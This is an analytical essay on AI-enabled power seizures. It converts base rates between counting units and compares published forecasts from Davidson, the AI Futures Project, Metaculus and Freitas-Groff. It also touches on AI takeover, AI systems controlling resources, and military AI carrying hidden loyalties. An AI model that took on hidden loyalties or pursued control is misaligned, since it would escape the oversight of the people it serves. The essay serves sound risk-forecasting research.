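When a record contains no seizures, we add half a seizure to the count, as before. When the forecast period contains several units, the chance of a seizure is 1 − exp(−rate × number of units). We count every successful seizure as lasting, which makes the estimates too high in the rows based on ordinary coups. The last column lists the inputs that we assumed rather than counted.

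| Unit and record | Calculation | Chance in ten years | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-years, all countries | 227 successful coups in 8,418 country-years | 23.6% | 138 countries |
| Leader-months, all countries | 0.46% a month for 120 months, half succeed | 24.2% | Success rate |
| Country-years, all democracies | 2.4% a year | 21.3% | 90 democracies |
| Country-years, rich old democracies | No coup in 1,800 country-years | 0.3% | The whole record |
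| Progress, rich old democracies | Same record, with a century of progress in ten years | 2.7% | The whole record, the speed-up |
| Would-be seizers | Five people, 2% try, 45% of attempts succeed | 4.4% | All three |
| Technological transitions | No home takeover in ten transitions | 4.5% | The list; AI's transition fits in ten years |
| Capability jumps | No home takeover in four military jumps | 10% | One such jump in ten years |
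| Davidson, July 2025 | 10% over 30 years | 3.5% | Risk spread evenly over the years |
| AI Futures Project | 2–20%, times a 90% chance of no AI takeover | 1.8–18% | Ten-year period, chance of AI takeover |

The figure in Davidson's row is probably too low for his own view, because he expects the danger to come from fast AI progress. If all his risk fell within the first ten years, the figure would be 10 per cent. The AI Futures row depends on the probability of AI takeover. We used Davidson's rough figure of 10 per cent, but a forecaster who put it at 50 per cent would get 1 to 10 per cent from the same guesses.

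The Metaculus question is harder to convert because its five years begin when AGI arrives. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving in the next five years would get at least 0.4 × 6 per cent, or 2.4 per cent, for an AI company becoming a military power within ten years. That figure depends mostly on the forecast of AGI, which has nothing to do with coups.

The two figures for all countries are almost the same because the change from country-years to leader-months cancels out. The 0.3 and 2.7 per cent figures for rich old democracies come from one invented record, and they differ tenfold only because we assumed a tenfold speed-up.

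Neither the record of transitions nor the record of jumps contains a home takeover, so their figures don't independently support an estimate of 4 to 10 per cent. Each figure comes from adding half an imaginary seizure to a count of zero and dividing by the number of cases plus one. Any list of ten harmless things would give 4.5 per cent by the same method, or 8.3 per cent under Laplace's rule.

### Spread between units and within them

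Davidson's 2021 forecasts of AGI, which count trials in calendar years, researcher-years or computation, are a useful benchmark. His central values for the three units differ by a factor of about four. The high value is 6 times the low one for calendar years, 7.5 times for researcher-years and 12.5 times for computation. If we weight the nine figures equally and compare their logarithms, differences between the units account for only about a seventh of the total variation (our arithmetic). Epoch AI reports that the first-trial probability affected his results more than any other input, including the definition of a trial.

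For power seizure, the five figures in our table that concern rich old democracies or home takeovers run from 0.3 to 10 per cent, a factor of 36. Without the calendar figure, they run from 2.7 to 10 per cent, less than a factor of four. The spread within a single unit varies much more. Counting by country-year gives 0.3 to 23.6 per cent, an 85-fold range, depending on which countries the forecaster includes. In the earlier examples, counting would-be seizers gave an eightfold range, depending on how likely each one is to try, and counting transitions gave a 3.5-fold range, depending on the length of the list.

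Davidson's factor of four applies only loosely here, partly because he calibrated his units to the same ordinary pace of research. Nobody has done this for seizures of power, where each unit comes with its own list of cases. Switching from country-years to transitions also means switching from coups to inventions, so part of the resulting difference in estimates comes from the change of cases.

The gap between estimates that count by years and those that count by progress also depends in large part on how much progress speeds up. For a forecaster who expects a century of progress in a decade, the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly ten when the probabilities are small. If AI speeds up progress by less than a factor of two, which is all that Anthropic had found by September 2026, they differ by less than a factor of two.

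People who agree on the unit and the event can still differ widely. Two crowds answered *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* under the same rules. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Peru 15 per cent, Nicaragua 25 and Russia 25. In July, traders on a prediction market gave the same countries 59, 64 and 41 per cent. By our arithmetic, the two forecasts for Peru imply yearly risks of 1.1 and 6.1 per cent. For Mali, which had two recent coups to learn from, the crowds gave 68 and 69 per cent. Both gave Thailand 38 per cent, so the traders' estimates were not uniformly higher.

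The AI Futures team is an even clearer case of disagreement that doesn't come from the unit. Its members use the same scenario and outcome, and all treat the AI transition as a single chance, yet their guesses differ tenfold.

### The same comparison for extinction

Freitas-Groff made a larger version of this comparison in 2023. Besides threatening inventions, he compared superhuman AI with known extinction threats, the arrival of a much more intelligent species, and defective products. He worked out the chance of extinction over ten years, over fifty years, and per event, for example per asteroid strike or over the lifetime of a new species. The table gives his weighted averages for four of the comparisons, and his overall average.

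| AI compared with | Ten years | Fifty years | Per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.12% |
| Newly intelligent species | 1.6% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.6% | 3.9% | Not given |
| Defective products | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Overall average | 1.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

Counting per whole event instead of per ten years raises the overall average about fivefold. Changing the comparison group moves the ten-year figure from 0.001 to 3.6 per cent, a factor of more than 3,000. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and nearly all of that range comes from what he compared AI with.

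For known extinction threats, the figure per event is over twenty times the fifty-year figure, because a threat such as an asteroid strike may not occur in any given fifty years. For intelligent species, the two figures differ by only a third, because the species has already arrived. Likewise, for AI, a forecaster's rate per transition will equal their rate per decade only if they are certain that the transition will happen within the decade.

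The figures for intelligent species also depend on both the unit and the reference class. About half of all large animal species died out after humans spread. Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape that had caused an extinction, so he divided that half by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6.3 per cent per species. Dividing by 450 species of primate gives 0.11 per cent. Counting both the primates and the lost animals by genus (a group of related species) gives 0.93 per cent. Switching from species to genera raises the primate figure about eightfold, while widening the class from humans to all primates lowers the per-species figure 450-fold.

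He also adjusted the ten-year and fifty-year figures for species. He assumed that superhuman AI would act faster than humans did, and used estimates of computing power to work out how much human history ten years of AI would equal. So his calendar figures already include a measure of progress.

His estimates of the share of resources that AI systems would control are higher, averaging 14 per cent over ten years, 16 per cent over fifty and 33 per cent per event. Because these are shares, and the controllers are machines, they don't measure the chance that a few people seize a state. But switching from extinction to control raises his ten-year average about fourteenfold, compared with fivefold for switching from ten years to a whole event.

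### Which events count

Converting between units can't reconcile estimates of different events. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defines its subject as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. On that definition, even a coup in the United States would only be a step towards extreme power concentration, because no government makes all the important decisions today. The article gives no probability, but anyone who adopted its definition should give a lower one than Davidson's for the same mechanism.

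Forethought's researchers suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first. If half of such seizures led to world domination, a 10 per cent chance of a US seizure would mean a 5 per cent chance of world domination. The AI Futures guesses are for world domination, so the equivalent figures for the United States should be higher. The guesses also leave out heads of state, so a forecast that covers everyone should be higher still.

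Davidson told 80,000 Hours that small groups have also taken countries through uprisings, which most lists of coups exclude. For rich democracies, whether to count executive coups matters more. Adding one executive takeover to our 1,800 event-free country-years triples the rate, from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent over ten years. A forecaster who treats Polity's 2025 downgrade of the United States as a breakdown would say that one of the kinds of event being counted has already happened there.

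The choice of country also matters. A reader's reply to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* suggests that the most exposed countries have weak states, little civilian control of the army, and digital infrastructure that depends on a few critical points. Someone who worries mainly about those countries could accept everything in the post and barely change their estimate for the United States.

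### How much AI multiplies the rate

Davidson's July figures imply that AI raises the American risk over thirty years from 2 to 10 per cent. Our invented record of rich democracies gives 0.8 per cent over the same period. The underlying hazard is 2.4 times as high in his estimate without AI as in our record, and adding AI multiplies it by another 5.2. The unit explains none of these differences, because all three figures count years. If the record included one executive takeover, it would give 2.5 per cent, slightly more than his estimate without AI, and the remaining difference would be entirely about AI.

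The argument for a large multiplier is that AI removes the need for helpers. Small forces have sometimes been enough even without AI. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Those plotters relied on other soldiers standing aside. Davidson says that a tenth of an army's AI systems might likewise suffice if the other nine tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

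Davidson, however, told Filan that he doesn't expect a general AI model to control every drone and robot directly. An army would have hundreds of specialised systems, and contractors and security staff would be looking for flaws. A hidden loyalty would have to survive the design of all these systems, and he doesn't know whether that is possible. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might turn out less capable than expected, that the gains from automating AI research might be too small to give anyone a lasting lead, and that a would-be dictator might not trust his own AI. Anyone persuaded by these points should use a small multiplier, whichever unit they count in.

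Future events could settle some of the disagreement. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance that by 2030 a G20 country would field a lethal weapon with no human involved in its decisions. If none does, the route through robot armies will look slower, and a forecaster who relies on that route should lower the multiplier for the next decade.

### Can the unit be separated from the evidence?

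A serious objection to dividing up the disagreement like this is that choosing a counting unit means claiming that the risk grows in proportion to it, which is a claim about what causes seizures. If two forecasters choose different units, they disagree about causes and so about the evidence, and it makes no sense to say that 30 or 40 per cent of their dispute is "about the unit".

Davidson's own figures give the objection some force. He gets from 2 to 10 per cent by multiplying a yearly hazard by 5.2. Another forecaster could reach 10 per cent with no multiplier by assuming that the next thirty years will contain 156 ordinary years of progress. Davidson treats the effect of AI as evidence about the rate, while the other forecaster includes it in the unit, and we can't tell from a single forecast which description is right.

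Evidence is also easier to use in some units than in others. The argument about Mythos fits naturally into a count of would-be seizers, because smaller coalitions mean more possible actors. Someone counting country-years can only include it through a multiplier, which they have to guess.

A related complaint is that forecasting from reference classes turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side cites the class it prefers and the argument ends up where intuition would have left it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of estimates is informative, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his results, the high numbers come mostly from the comparison with humans' effect on other species, so a person who finds that comparison silly knows which part of the case for worry to reject.

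The best reply to the inseparability objection is similarly that people can calculate with a unit without believing in it. If two people both work out a forecast in years, then both in units of progress, and remain tenfold apart each time, the unit doesn't explain their disagreement. If the gap closes when they use the same unit, they disagree about what drives the risk, and they can look for evidence on that. The unit doesn't explain the tenfold gap in the AI Futures guesses, because everyone there uses the same one.

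Where a multiplier and a unit give the same forecast, as in the 10 per cent example, we can tell them apart by changing the conditions. If the transition takes thirty years instead of three, the total risk hardly changes if risk follows progress, but grows roughly tenfold if it follows the years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, did something similar for harms caused by AI. It collected forecasts from experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on past questions) under specified scenarios of AI progress, which partly isolates the risk that rapid progress adds. We know of no survey that has done the same for seizures of power.

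The objection is therefore right that there is no neutral unit, and that how much of a dispute comes from the unit depends partly on how each side describes its beliefs. But the comparison still shows which change in belief would change the forecast most.

### Finding where two forecasters differ

Two people who disagree about the risk can locate their difference in five steps.

1. Agree on the event, and test the wording on old cases. Would Venezuela count, and if so, from which year? Would a company that controls a government without replacing it?
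2. Agree on the country, the period and any conditions, such as no AI takeover, and convert both forecasts to match.
3. Write down the rate without AI, and the record it comes from.
4. Write down how many units the forecast period contains, and how much AI multiplies the rate per unit. Check that the multiplier doesn't count the speed-up a second time.
5. Convert both probabilities to total hazards, using −ln(1 − P), and see which input accounts for the largest factor between them.

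The last step uses hazards because inputs multiply neatly there, whereas with probabilities the answer depends on the order in which the inputs change.

In an invented example, a political scientist counts only coups in rich old democracies, expects the next ten years to bring ten ordinary years of progress, and thinks AI doubles the rate per unit. She puts the chance of a power seizure in that decade at 0.55 per cent. An AI forecaster also counts executive takeovers, which triples the rate, expects fifty ordinary years of progress, and thinks AI multiplies the rate per unit by four. He gets 15.3 per cent. His total hazard is 30 times hers, a factor of 3 from the events counted, 5 from the amount of progress, and 2 from the AI multiplier. On a logarithmic scale, the unit, which determines how the amount of progress enters the estimate, accounts for nearly half of the gap, the events for a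 third, and the multiplier for a fifth.

If they had compared probabilities directly, the order in which she adopted his inputs would have mattered. Adopting his fifty years of progress raises her forecast by 2.2 percentage points if she does it first, but by 12 points if she adopts his other two inputs beforehand.

The unit is their largest difference only because he expects progress to go five times as fast. If he expected it to go twice as fast, his forecast would be 6.4 per cent and his hazard 12 times hers. The unit would then explain about 28 per cent of the gap and the definition of a seizure 44 per cent, so the definition would be the first thing to discuss. They could start by going through past takeovers one by one, without predicting anything about AI.
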